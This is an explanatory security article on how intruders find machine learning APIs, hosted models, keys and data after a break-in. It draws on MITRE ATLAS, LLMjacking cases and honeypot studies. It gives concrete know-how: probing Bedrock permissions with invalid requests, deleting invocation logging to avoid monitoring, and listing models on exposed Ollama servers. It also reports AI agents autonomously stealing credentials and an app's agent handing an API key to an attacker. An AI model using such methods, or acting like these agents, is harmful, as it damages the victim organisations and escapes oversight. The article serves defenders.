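# How Intruders Search for Machine Learning APIs and Data After a Break-in

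## What an intruder looks for in a machine learning system

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and many companies now use large language models (LLMs), which produce text, in their chat assistants and coding tools. Other software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send a request to another and get a reply. The system behind the API also includes stores of training data, records of old experiments, and the keys each part uses to log in to the next.

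People who break into an organisation rarely know how its machine learning system is laid out. They start with a foothold, which is initial access to the victim's systems or cloud account through, for example, a stolen key, a compromised server or an employee's login. From there they look for models and data within reach. Security specialists call this search "discovery", and what the intruder can then steal or alter depends heavily on it.

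Much of the vocabulary comes from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), lists sixteen tactics, which are the aims an attacker may have at some stage of an attack. Under each tactic, it lists techniques for achieving that aim. The wording changes often. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the project has moved to monthly releases and that one phase of work with outside companies helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

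### The parts and what they hold

Outsiders reach a machine learning system through its inference endpoint, a network address that accepts inputs for a model and returns its outputs. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) The endpoint holds the model in memory and often logs the requests it receives. Customers or internal applications may send it requests, but only a small operations team should be able to replace the model. Many companies don't run their own endpoint and instead rent one through a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock, which lets a cloud account call models that the provider hosts. Permission to call a model is then an account setting, and an account may have it even if its owner has never used machine learning.

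A company that uses several model providers tends to put a gateway in front of them. The gateway passes each request from the company's applications to the right provider and holds the providers' keys. Only the gateway's administrators need to see those keys. An intruder who takes over this one machine gains paid access to every provider the company uses, and possibly the text of everyone's prompts.

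A model registry stores trained models with their versions and settings. Data scientists write to it and deployment software reads from it, often without human review, so an intruder with write access can control which models the company runs. The training data is usually in object storage, a cloud service that keeps files in named containers called buckets. Data engineers and automated training jobs need access to the buckets. Analysts often have it too, because someone once needed a sample and nobody revoked the permission.

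Systems that answer questions about a company's own documents add a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. In this design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software fetches the passages closest to a question and gives them to a language model with the question. Staff normally see the store only through the chat window, and the application queries it under its own identity, which may have access to more of it than any one employee does. MITRE notes that a RAG database can include most of an organisation's internal documents, and that passwords and keys get in by accident when somebody writes them into a document that the system later ingests.

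Intruders also look for the tools that data scientists use to develop models, such as notebooks and experiment trackers. A notebook is a file that mixes code with its results and the author's notes, and data scientists commonly run notebooks on a shared server that can reach the training data. An experiment tracker records the settings and scores of every training run and where the finished model file went, and the whole team can usually read it. These tools get less attention than production systems because they don't serve customers, but an intruder who doesn't know how the machine learning system is laid out can learn most of it from them.

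MITRE lists most of these parts as places an intruder may move to or collect data from. It also lists AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them search files, send mail or run code. Agents commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

### Before the break-in and after it

MITRE ATLAS describes two kinds of search, Reconnaissance and Discovery. In Reconnaissance, an attacker collects facts about an AI system to help plan later steps. This can be passive, such as reading the victim's research papers and engineering blogs, or it can involve direct contact, such as scanning a network for open ports or writing to a company's service address and inspecting the reply for signs that an agent manages the inbox. In Discovery, which takes place after a compromise, the adversary is "trying to figure out your AI environment". Intruders get their bearings and explore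 what they can control around their point of entry, often using the operating system's own tools.

Finding the same fact can count as Reconnaissance or Discovery, depending on where the attacker looks. For example, an attacker may want to know which documents a company's chat assistant draws on. Working this out from public documentation, or from references in the assistant's answers, is a Reconnaissance technique called Gather RAG-Indexed Targets. Reading it from the assistant's configuration after a break-in is a Discovery technique called Embedded Knowledge. The difference matters in practice because the second search happens on systems whose logs the defender controls.

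However, MITRE also points out that legitimate access to an inference API is enough to discover a model's family or its range of outputs, both of which ATLAS lists under Discovery. A paying customer can do that without breaking in, so the tactic is better read as a description of what someone is trying to learn than as proof of a break-in.

In the ATLAS matrix, Reconnaissance comes first and Discovery tenth, between Credential Access (stealing passwords and keys) and Lateral Movement (going from one system to others). In real intrusions, the steps from Credential Access to Lateral Movement happen more than once. An intruder who lists the programs running on a server may find AI software that needs a token to log in to another system. The intruder can then use that token to enter the other system and start searching again there.

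### The discovery techniques

Since September 2025, each technique in ATLAS has had a maturity rating, which records the level of evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the ratings. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system. Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 release rates the discovery techniques as follows.

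| Technique | What the searcher learns | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Discover AI Artifacts (T0007) | Which data systems, model stores and supporting software exist | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Model Family (T0014) | What general kind of model this is | Feasible |
| Discover AI Model Ontology (T0013) | The set of outputs a predictive model can give | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Model Outputs (T0063) | Scores and other outputs not intended for the user | Demonstrated |
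| Discover LLM System Information (T0069) | A language model's standing instructions, special characters and keywords | Demonstrated |
| Discover LLM Hallucinations (T0062) | Names of packages, sites or companies that a model invents | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration (T0084) | An agent's data sources, tools and triggers | Demonstrated |
| Process Discovery (T0089) | Which AI software is running on a machine | Demonstrated |
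| Cloud Service Discovery (T0075) | Which cloud services, hosted models among them, an account has | Realized |

Discover AI Artifacts is the broadest of these techniques. According to MITRE, adversaries look through sources that aren't public to find out which AI artifacts a system holds and to learn more about each one. The artifacts can include software for training and deploying models, systems that manage training and test data, container registries (stores of packaged software, which may contain models), code repositories and collections of ready-made models. What adversaries find helps them choose targets for theft or disruption and tailor attacks to those targets.

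A model's family is its general type, such as a particular developer's line of language models. An intruder may find the family in documentation or identify it from the model's responses to carefully constructed inputs. Knowing the family helps because an attack that works on one model may well work on others in the same family.

A model's ontology is the set of outputs it can give, such as the types of object an image detector can recognise. It can reveal how the victim uses the model and what the model cannot name. According to MITRE, an intruder can discover the ontology through repeated queries that force the model to run through its outputs, or from a configuration file or documentation. If a classifier has 100 labels that random inputs trigger equally often, and each query reveals one label, it takes 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519 queries on average, to see them all. It takes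 more if some labels are rare. If the endpoint returns a score for every label, one query is enough. Reading the configuration file once is also enough, and a foothold in the victim's systems can make that possible. ATLAS applies this technique to predictive AI only, which is reasonable because a language model has no short list of possible answers. The closest equivalent for a language model is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the builder gives it.

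Cloud Service Discovery is the only one of the nine techniques rated Realized, the top rating. The rating is based on LLMjacking, the use or resale of someone else's model access at the owner's expense. MITRE describes tools that check credentials and list the available models across ten AI services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. Real intruders probably look for registries and datasets too, since the same release also rates AI Artifact Collection, the gathering of models and datasets for theft or later attacks, as Realized, and somebody who collects a dataset has generally had to find it first. The techniques for finding them are probably rated lower because a theft gives the victim something to report, whereas a directory listing usually doesn't.

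### Three questions

From the intruder's side the techniques serve three questions: what is here, what may this identity do, and what is it worth?

An intruder can find some information by enumeration, which means asking each system to list what it holds. This covers artifacts, processes, cloud services and agent configurations. It also covers the state of the defences, since MITRE counts security monitoring and logging among the services an intruder may enumerate.

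An "identity" in the second question is the account under which a request is made, whether it belongs to a person or a program. An identity may be able to see a bucket's name without being able to open it, or read a model without being able to replace it. ATLAS has no discovery technique devoted to finding out what an identity is allowed to do. The closest is a remark under Cloud Service Discovery that a cloud provider's tools can list the resources and policy definitions an identity can access. These permissions often determine how bad an incident is. MITRE observes that compromised credentials may carry write access to artifacts used in development or production. An intruder with that access could sabotage the artifacts as well as read them.

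What an intruder looks for depends on how they plan to use it. Someone who resells model access wants expensive models and a high spending limit. A competitor wants the model itself or training data that was costly to collect and label. Someone planning to fool a fraud detector wants its ontology (the categories it can output) and its scores, and might ignore a far more valuable language model on the same network.

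### What each form of authentication gives away

Authentication is how a system establishes who is asking. Four arrangements are common around machine learning systems, and they fail in different ways.

Some machine learning services have no authentication, which is usual for tools written for a single researcher's machine or a trusted internal network. Anyone who can reach the address can use the service, so only the network boundary protects it, and an intruder with access to any machine inside that boundary can use it too. Any log shows a network address but no user name.

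A service that uses one shared key accepts any request containing that secret string. Every application that calls the service needs access to the key, so it ends up in many places. MITRE lists command histories, environment variables (settings that the operating system hands to each program) and agent configuration files as places where credentials are found, and notes that people often choose these over a proper vault for convenience. The service can't distinguish a thief with the key from any other holder. Cancelling the key breaks every application that depends on it, which gives the owner a reason to hesitate during a break-in.

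If each user has a separate token, a stolen token exposes only what that user could reach, and only while it stays valid. The log then records the intruder's activity under the victim's name. Because a token stands in for the whole login, the thief may not need the password or any second factor. In June 2026, MITRE added a technique for one variant, the theft and reuse of web session cookies, which browsers use to show that a user has already logged in. For AI systems, such a cookie may give access to chat histories, agent control panels or a model provider's billing and settings pages.

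A cloud role is a set of permissions that the cloud provider attaches to a machine or program. Software on the machine requests short-lived credentials from the provider, so nobody has to keep a password in a file. Anything else running on that machine can usually request them too. Although the credentials expire, an intruder who remains on the machine can keep getting new ones and do anything the role permits. On a training server, that could include accessing every bucket in the account. Roles are still better than stored passwords in most respects, but the damage from a break-in depends more on how broad the permissions are than on how strong the secret is.

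### An invented example

Imagine an insurer that runs a model to sort claims and a chat assistant for its staff. An intruder logs in to the company's notebook server with an analyst's reused password. She sends no request to any other system and only reads what is in front of her:

- folders named after projects, one of them containing a trained model file from the spring;
- notebooks with the results of their last run still in them, including twenty rows of real claims with names and amounts;
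- a small configuration file with the claims model's four labels: pay, review, refuse, refer to fraud team;
- a command history that contains the name of a storage bucket and the address of the experiment tracker;
- an environment variable with a key for the model gateway;
- a list of running programs, among them a training job and a vector database;
- the installed software libraries, with version numbers.

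She has most of an answer to the first question, and she has learned the model's ontology without querying it. She can see from the twenty rows that the data is real and so worth something. She has almost no answer to the second question. Knowing the bucket's name doesn't give her permission to open it, and the gateway key may have expired in March. She can only find out by using the key, which will leave a line in the gateway's log. Until then, she has done only what an analyst might do on an ordinary morning, and unless the server records which files people open, the company may never learn what she read.

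### Where the evidence comes from

Discovery is hard to study mainly because it leaves fewer traces than any other part of an intrusion. Public information about it comes from four kinds of source, each biased in its own way.

Victims' own reports are the only ones written by people who know what was on the systems, such as whether a bucket the intruder listed held test files or the company's best dataset. But victims publish only the intrusions they noticed, they write with lawyers and customers in mind, and they can reconstruct only what their logs recorded. A report may therefore omit a search of the model registry because the registry had no access log.

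Security vendors collect telemetry, the records that their products send back from customers' machines and cloud accounts. Telemetry covers many victims and can show that the same tool or sequence of steps recurs, but it covers only customers and only the layer that the product monitors. A product that reads cloud logs will find cloud-based discovery but miss an intruder reading notebooks, which may be partly why Cloud Service Discovery has the top rating and related techniques do not. Vendors also have a commercial interest in reporting attacks, and they seldom report how many systems were not attacked.

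A honeypot is a decoy system that researchers run to record what attackers do. Because it has no legitimate users, it can record a visit from the first connection, including the looking around that is missing from other sources. Most visitors are people and programs, including other researchers, that scan the whole internet for anything open. Honeypots are therefore useful for studying indiscriminate searching, but they provide little evidence about an intruder who chose one company and got in with a stolen login. Careful attackers may also recognise the decoy and leave. MITRE gives a rating of Realized to the practice of checking for signs of an analysis environment and changing behaviour if they are found. That entry concerns malware in virtual machines, but attackers who took the same precaution would leave less for a honeypot to record.

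Authorised tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack it or researchers attack a copy they built, show what an intruder could find and how long it would take. Unlike criminals, the testers can record every step, including the failures. But they also work within an agreed scope, may know the system beforehand, and look for models because that is their assignment. A successful test is therefore good evidence that an attack path exists, but it does little to show that any intruder has used it.

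## Stolen cloud keys and hosted models

In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack that it named LLMjacking. An intruder broke into a server through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found keys to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. The intruder used the keys to look for language models the account could call through Amazon Bedrock, in particular Anthropic's Claude.

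Sysdig traced the requests to a credential-checking script of the kind MITRE describes. The script covered ten AI services and checked what each key could do, what quota it had and, where possible, whether the owner was logging model use, all without running real prompts. The code contained a reference to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that puts many model accounts behind a single address. Customers of such a proxy can send prompts without seeing the keys, so Sysdig concluded that the intruder probably meant to sell access.

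*When AI Gets Hijacked* describes cases among the clients of Permiso, another security company, and the company's own experiment. It dates the first misuse of Bedrock that Permiso saw to 20 February 2024, before the practice had a name. Until then, someone who found an AWS key would usually try to send spam, mine cryptocurrency or gain more permissions. Within about six months, Bedrock was among the services thieves tried first.

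### How an error reveals a permission

The intruder in Sysdig's case tested Bedrock with a request that could not succeed. It named a Claude model and set the maximum length of the reply to minus one token. (Tokens are the words and word fragments in which providers measure text.)

A cloud service typically checks that the key is genuine, then that the key's holder may call this model, and then that the request is valid, before running the model. The error message shows which check failed. "AccessDenied" means that the request failed the permission check. "ValidationException" comes from the later check on the request itself, so the request must already have passed the permission check. From that error, the intruder learned that the account had an active Claude model and that the stolen key could use it. The account wasn't billed for the request because the model produced no text.

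The test takes little effort, but it leaves a trace in CloudTrail, the AWS log of API calls in an account. The log kept the failed call and its error, and Sysdig wrote an alert for that combination. Some legitimate developers will also trigger the alert, because ordinary programming mistakes cause validation errors too.

Permiso saw attackers use a different test, an undocumented call that the AWS website normally makes when a customer browses the list of models. The reply shows separately whether the identity is authorised, whether the account has signed up for the model, and whether the region offers it. In Permiso's example, only the sign-up was missing. That result would be useful to an attacker, because signing up only took a short form with a company name, a website and a reason.

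Sysdig warned in May 2024 that this form would slow attackers down but was not a security measure. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that by September attackers were enabling models themselves. Permiso found that they reused the victim's form if there was one and otherwise filled in their own. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* describes a later case, based on an investigation by the security company Fortinet, in which someone with a leaked administrator key created a new user, subscribed it to models through the AWS marketplace and began calling them.

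### Whether anyone is recording

AWS CloudTrail records who called which model and when, but not the prompt or the reply. AWS can store those in a separate invocation log, which is off by default. Intruders care about the invocation log because it would show what they, or their customers, are asking the model to do.

The May 2024 intruder asked Bedrock for its invocation log settings. OAI Reverse Proxy checks these settings automatically and by default won't use an AWS key if logging is on, so turning on logging may deter some resellers. By September 2024, Sysdig was seeing attackers delete the logging configuration. This stops prompts from being logged, but CloudTrail still records which models the intruder calls. Attackers also adopted a new Bedrock call, Converse, within 30 days of its launch. It works much like the older call but appears in CloudTrail under a different name, so an alert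 that matches only the old name will miss it.

These checks also bias what researchers know about how attackers use stolen models. Sysdig and Permiso could only read the prompts of attackers who hadn't checked for logging or didn't care about it. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig analysed were role-play, mostly sexual. Permiso recorded over 75,000 successful model calls in two days, almost all of them sexual role-play and a small share involving child sexual exploitation. Someone using a stolen model to write malware would have more reason to check for logging first, and so would be missing from both samples.

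### What the victim pays

Sysdig estimated in May 2024 that a hijacked account could cost its owner over $46,000 a day. This is a worst case for Claude 2, calculated from prices and limits, and not a bill that anyone received. The inputs were:

- a price of $0.008 per 1,000 tokens sent to the model and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens it returned, which Sysdig averaged to $0.016;
- a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute;
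- use of the model in four AWS regions at once.

At the limit, one region costs 500 × $0.016 = $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, and four regions cost $46,080 a day. The averaged price assumes equal amounts of input and output. If all the tokens were input, the daily total would be $23,040, and if all were output, it would be $69,120. The calculation also assumes that a thief runs at the limit all day and night, which is less realistic. Of more than 85,000 requests that Sysdig detected over several months of 2024, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July. In September, Sysdig raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for thieves who used Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model.

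Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) provides better evidence, including usage figures from a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. The proxy handled 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days. Its own software estimated the cost at $21,868 by pricing every token at the cheaper input rate, while Sysdig estimated $49,596 by using the average of the input and output prices. The true cost was probably closer to the lower figure, because most of the tokens were probably input. The average exchange was about 16,700 tokens, far longer than a normal chat reply, so most of it was probably earlier conversation that the software sent again with each new message.

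The proxy was using $4,800 to $10,800 worth of models a day, well below Sysdig's worst case for a single account. Most of that was Claude 3 Opus on Bedrock, and the snapshot listed only one AWS key, so a single owner may have paid for most of it. If the operator had paid for the usage, he or she would have needed 4,800 to 10,800 subscribers at $30 a month to cover the bill. The snapshot showed 18 people using the proxy when it was taken.

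By 2026, actual bills had reached the earlier worst-case estimate. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and cumulative charges of up to $1 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. In one case in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call, compared with at most 37 cents on the 2025 proxy. Companies tend to call Mandiant after a serious break-in, so these cases are probably worse than average.

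The thief in that case was supplying a resale service. According to Google's researchers, some groups break in and others pool the stolen access and resell it. The service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports a related trade in access to model servers that their owners left open.

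### Keys leaked on purpose

Incident reports usually begin after the thief has found the key, so researchers have deliberately leaked keys to observe what happens earlier. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes one such experiment by Entro, a company that sells protection for machine accounts. Entro's researchers set up several AWS environments and posted working keys on GitHub, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and in developer forums on Reddit. The keys gave limited access to some services but did not allow anyone to run a model. For every attempt to use a key, the researchers recorded the time, the source, the software used and the action requested.

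On average, the first attempt came 17 minutes after a leak, and the fastest came after 9 minutes. Cabra doesn't give the number of keys, so the average may be based on only a few. Some of the early visitors may have been researchers who scan for leaks to report them. However, Permiso got a similar result when it put a key on GitHub on 25 June 2024 and saw attempts to use Bedrock within minutes.

Before trying to run any models, one of the intruders Entro observed asked AWS for the account's costs and usage, and another made nine calls in a row to find out which models were available. Cabra suggests that they wanted to judge the account's value without running up charges or setting off alarms. A history of high spending is useful to a thief because the account probably has generous limits and new charges will stand out less. Queries about permissions are free and look like routine administration.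 The intruders then tried hundreds of times to run models, but permissions blocked every attempt.

The key-checking scripts that Sysdig found in 2025 automate the same assessment. They sort AWS keys by whether the holder can see billing, change a user's permissions or call particular versions of Claude. They look up the subscription tier and quota for OpenAI keys, and for Azure they also check whether content filtering is on. Sysdig found that thieves were testing cloud credentials for model access before selling them, and the results presumably affect the price.

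A theft from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, shows why heavy users make good targets. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, a METR researcher had built an app with AI-written code, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. In March 2026 an attacker found the app and asked its AI agent for the API key. The attacker then used $600,000 of model credits over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR didn't notice because its own experiments use large volumes of tokens and often produce odd errors. The model's developer had also donated the credits, so there was no bill that would have revealed the theft.

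Two of Cabra's interpretations are less convincing. Nobody in the experiment used the AWS call that returns the identity a key belongs to, although it is a standard first step. Cabra thinks attackers avoid the call because defenders watch for it, but that can't be true of attackers in general. One of the scripts Sysdig found validates keys through the service that provides this call, and an intruder in May 2026 began with the call itself. Cabra also attributes requests labelled as coming from Firefox to humans, but any program can use a browser's label, and Permiso found attackers' software making calls that normally come from the AWS website.

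Permiso's experiment also tested AWS's response, because the leaked key could run models. AWS spotted the leak on the first day and emailed the account's owner. On 1 August it applied a quarantine policy to the key, but the policy didn't cover Bedrock then. One attacker's use rose into the thousands of calls on 5 August, and AWS blocked further use of Bedrock about 35 hours later, 42 days after the first misuse. Permiso had left the key active on purpose. An owner who read the first email and cancelled the key would have stopped the misuse, so the delay matters mostly to owners who rely on the cloud provider to step in.

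### The intrusion of November 2025

Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstruct an attack on 28 November 2025 that their employer, Sysdig, observed. The attackers began by finding working AWS keys in storage buckets that the victim had left open to the public. The keys were among documents for a retrieval-augmented generation system. The buckets' names followed the conventions of common AI tools, and the attackers were searching for such names.

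The keys belonged to a user that the company had probably created to automate its work with Bedrock. This user could read most of the account and change programs in Lambda, an AWS service that runs small pieces of code on request, but was not an administrator.

| Hours and minutes | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Took the keys from the public buckets |
| 0:06 | Failed to take on two administrator roles, then succeeded with three others |
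| 0:08 | Rewrote an existing Lambda program and used it to create keys for an administrator |
| 0:11 | Created a new user with administrator rights |
| 0:58 to 1:51 | Called hosted models 13 times |
| 1:00 | Created keys for two more users, one with full access to Bedrock |
| 1:05 to 1:35 | Searched storage, stored secrets, databases and AI services |
| 1:42 | Tried to rent powerful graphics processors, got a smaller machine and shut it down after five minutes |
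| 1:51 | Lost access |

The rest of the attack depended on the step at eight minutes, when the intruder rewrote a Lambda program. Every Lambda program runs under a role, and this one had an administrator's role. The stolen user could not create keys for an administrator, but it could change the code of a program that could. The intruder needed three versions of the code. The first targeted a user called adminGH, who was not an administrator despite the name. A defender who looked only at the stolen user's own permissions could easily have missed this route.

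The intruder searched Bedrock for its standard models and for the company's custom models, agents and knowledge bases, which are document stores for retrieval. The company had no agents or knowledge bases there, so those searches found nothing. The intruder also searched for models, endpoints and training jobs in SageMaker, the AWS service for building models, and read the findings of Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that helps account owners see who can reach which resources. An intruder can use those findings to identify further ways in.

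Before using any models, the intruder checked whether invocation logging was on and found it turned off. The intruder then made 13 calls to at least nine models, including several versions of Claude, an image generator and a model that turns text into numbers for searching. So few calls to so many models look more like a trial than a resale business. But the intruder had also stored a file in one of the victim's buckets that would have set up a public web address where any visitor could get Bedrock credentials. The intruder lost access before using it.

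Besides gaining access to models, the intruder used administrator rights to collect stored secrets, program code, logs and internal files. Google's investigators found a similar mixture in 2026. Help Net Security describes one intruder who searched a victim's data warehouse for database credentials, administrator passwords and columns of sensitive data. Closing such a case just because the model bill has stopped growing would be a mistake.

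### The evidence for AI assistance

Brucato and Clark argue that the November intruder used language models throughout the attack to explore the account, write code and make decisions. Their evidence varies in quality.

The strongest evidence that the intruder used a language model is in the code. A script for setting up the rented machine tried to download training software from a GitHub page under Anthropic's name that has never existed. Language models often invent plausible names like this, and a person has little reason to. The rewritten Lambda program had explanatory comments in Serbian and thorough error handling, which are typical of model-written code but also of careful programmers. The intruder named one session "claude-session", which suggests a model was involved but proves little, since anyone can choose any name.

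Brucato and Clark also point to attempts to enter AWS accounts that didn't belong to the victim. Two of the account numbers were digits in ascending and descending order, which they read as a model's hallucinations. But the ascending number, 123456789012, is a standard placeholder in Amazon's documentation, so a person who copied an example without editing it would have made the same mistake.

Speed is the main argument that a language model made decisions in real time. Eight minutes is fast, and at least the final version of the Lambda program was written for this victim, since it named one of the company's administrators. But the method was already public, and someone who had used it before could have arrived with most of the code ready. The evidence makes it likely that a language model wrote some of the scripts, but it doesn't establish whether a person or a model chose each step.

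### Agents in 2026

The case that an AI agent carried out the attack is stronger for an intrusion on 10 May 2026. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) calls it the first agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig has captured, which implies that the company does not count the November attack as agent-driven.

The attacker entered through a flaw in marimo, a notebook program, on a server open to the internet. Within half a minute, the attacker was searching the server's files and settings for credentials, and found two sets of cloud keys. About an hour later, the attacker used one of them to open AWS Secrets Manager, a vault for passwords and keys, and took a login key for another server. From there, the attacker copied the contents of an internal database in under two minutes. Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, but his timestamps run from 18:23 to 19:32, or about 69 minutes. He also gives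 the pause before the first AWS call as 48 minutes in one place and four in another. The pause matters because it left plenty of time for a person to look at the stolen keys and decide how to use them.

Clark gives four signs that an agent composed the commands during the final stage:

- The attacker copied specific tables from a database that nothing on the server identified. Clark thinks a model guessed their names from its general knowledge of AI software. However, the attacker had asked for a list of tables eight seconds earlier and may simply have read the names there.
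- A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among commands that arrived about every ten seconds from six network addresses. This looks like a planning note from a model. It could also be a note that someone left in a prepared script.
- The commands put markers between results, cut long outputs short and threw away error messages. All of this suits a model that has to read the output and can only take in a limited amount of text, though Clark accepts that well-made scripts may have any one of these features.
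- The attacker took values from one result and used them in the next command. For example, a password from a file went straight into the database queries. Clark concedes that a script could do this too, with enough work.

None of these is decisive alone, but together they make an agent the most likely explanation for those two minutes. They are much weaker evidence about the hour before. The attacker used working AWS keys to reach the database and, as far as Clark reports, never tried to run a hosted model.

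Two later reports describe agents that stole credentials on a much larger scale. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker inside one company's cloud account built a system of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The system compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled technical problems without an operator.

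In November 2026, Amazon described agents that had spent a month stealing model keys from AI applications exposed to the internet. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon learned this from decoys it had set up to look like popular services for reaching language models. The agents' requests to these decoys contained their own working notes. According to the notes, the agents graded each stolen key by whether it worked and what it could reach, then added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents themselves ran on language models accessed through the pool, so each working key helped them search for more. The notes list hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them.

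## Open model servers: how strangers find, identify and alter them

Many organisations run language models on their own machines instead of renting them from a cloud provider, and intruders can often use those models without a stolen key. Ollama, the program researchers have studied most, is free software that downloads models and runs them on a laptop or server. Applications send it requests through an API that has no login.

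### From a private server to a public one

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. A developer who wants to use its models from another machine can change one setting so that Ollama listens on all of its host's network addresses. If one of those addresses is public and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can use the models. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries.

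Docker, a common tool for running packaged software, can expose an Ollama server even when its owner has blocked Ollama in ufw, a popular Linux firewall tool. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Ollama's own Docker example opens the program to other machines, and that Docker routes the traffic around ufw. The owner may therefore believe the server is private when it isn't.

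Ollama users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that Ollama's founder turned down working code for one in September 2024 because companies handle logins in different ways. He recommended putting a proxy in front of Ollama to check passwords before passing requests on. A proxy works, but people who expose a server by accident are unlikely to have set one up. LeakIX points out that the database MongoDB also once shipped without a login, and that its developers changed the defaults after attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms.

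### What anyone can ask

One request to an open Ollama server returns the name and exact size of every model on it, and another returns the software version. The server also lists what each model can do. Over 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's study advertised tool calling, which lets a model request that a program be run, and 22% had models that accept images. Some replies included system prompts, and at least 201 hosts used a standard prompt that instructs the model to ignore its safety training.

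SentinelLABS treats open servers with tool calling as the most severe risk it found, because such a server could carry out actions as well as write text. However, the "tool calling" label means only that the model can request tool calls. The application that sends the prompt normally supplies and runs the tools, so a stranger who finds a bare Ollama server with such a model would have to connect their own tools to it. The owner is in more danger when the exposed service is a complete agent or retrieval system already connected to the company's tools and documents.

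Ollama has no user accounts, so anyone who can list the models on a server can also run them, copy them to another server, add new ones and delete existing ones.

An intruder inside a company's network can do all of this from any machine that can reach a server without authentication. The default setting still lets other programs on the same machine connect, so someone who has broken into a website there can query the model too. LeakIX notes that Ollama doesn't log requests by default, so the search may leave no record on the server. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* recommends proper logins even for model servers that only company staff can reach. Almost all the public evidence about strangers comes from servers on the open internet, so it is unknown how often intruders search for Ollama inside company networks.

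### What the decoys recorded

Strangers can find a new server within hours. Kaspersky describes an experiment, published in April 2026, in which an investigator made a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, look like a powerful AI server. A script answered requests by choosing the closest match from 500 answers saved from a real model, so the device didn't need to run one. Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, found the device within three hours. An hour later, the device began to receive requests that looked like a search for AI software. Over the next month it handled more than 113,000 requests, about 26,000 (23%) of them concerning AI.

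In the last week, the investigator counted 175 attempts to use the supposed model. During the experiment, visitors asked it to process technical documents about a microprocessor, write an erotic novel and organise social media posts about new software flaws. One tried to reach Anthropic's models through it. None tried to take over the machine itself, which surprised Kaspersky's editors, who suspect gaps in the logging.

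Amazon's decoys suggest that attacks now start much sooner than they used to. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), the median time between switching on a decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The shortest time in 2026 was 87 seconds.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports that the company's Ollama decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, and it identifies two campaigns.

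In the first, visitors told the decoys to download a model from an address that the visitors controlled. If a server tries the download, its connection to that address proves that it accepts commands from strangers and can reach the internet. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the requests had the same technical signature, so the same automated tool probably sent them. The visitors confirmed the connections with a service that security researchers commonly use, and GreyNoise thinks they were probably researchers or people looking for flaws to report for a reward. It says the scale, and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, suggest that some were pushing the limits of acceptable research.

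The second campaign began on 28 December 2025. In eleven days, two addresses made 80,469 sessions and tried more than 73 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Ollama can't run those models, because their developers don't release them for download. GreyNoise concluded that the visitors were looking for badly configured proxies that would pass a request to a commercial provider at the owner's expense. This campaign made up 88% of all the sessions in the study, so the headline figure mostly reflects traffic from two addresses.

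GreyNoise attributes the second campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had a history of attacks on other software, trying to exploit more than 200 known flaws between them. That history is reasonable evidence of bad intent, although hosting companies can reassign addresses to different customers.

From 22 February to 3 June 2026, Zenity Labs ran decoys that imitated Ollama and three related programs, including the model gateway LiteLLM. The researchers report that visitors first check that the server is running, then find out which models it has, and then test what those models can do, for example by asking for the system prompt or a list of files.

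| Type of request | Requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Short greetings and version checks | About 60,000 | 235 |
| Reading the list of models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 |
| Asking the model what it is | 446 | 57 |

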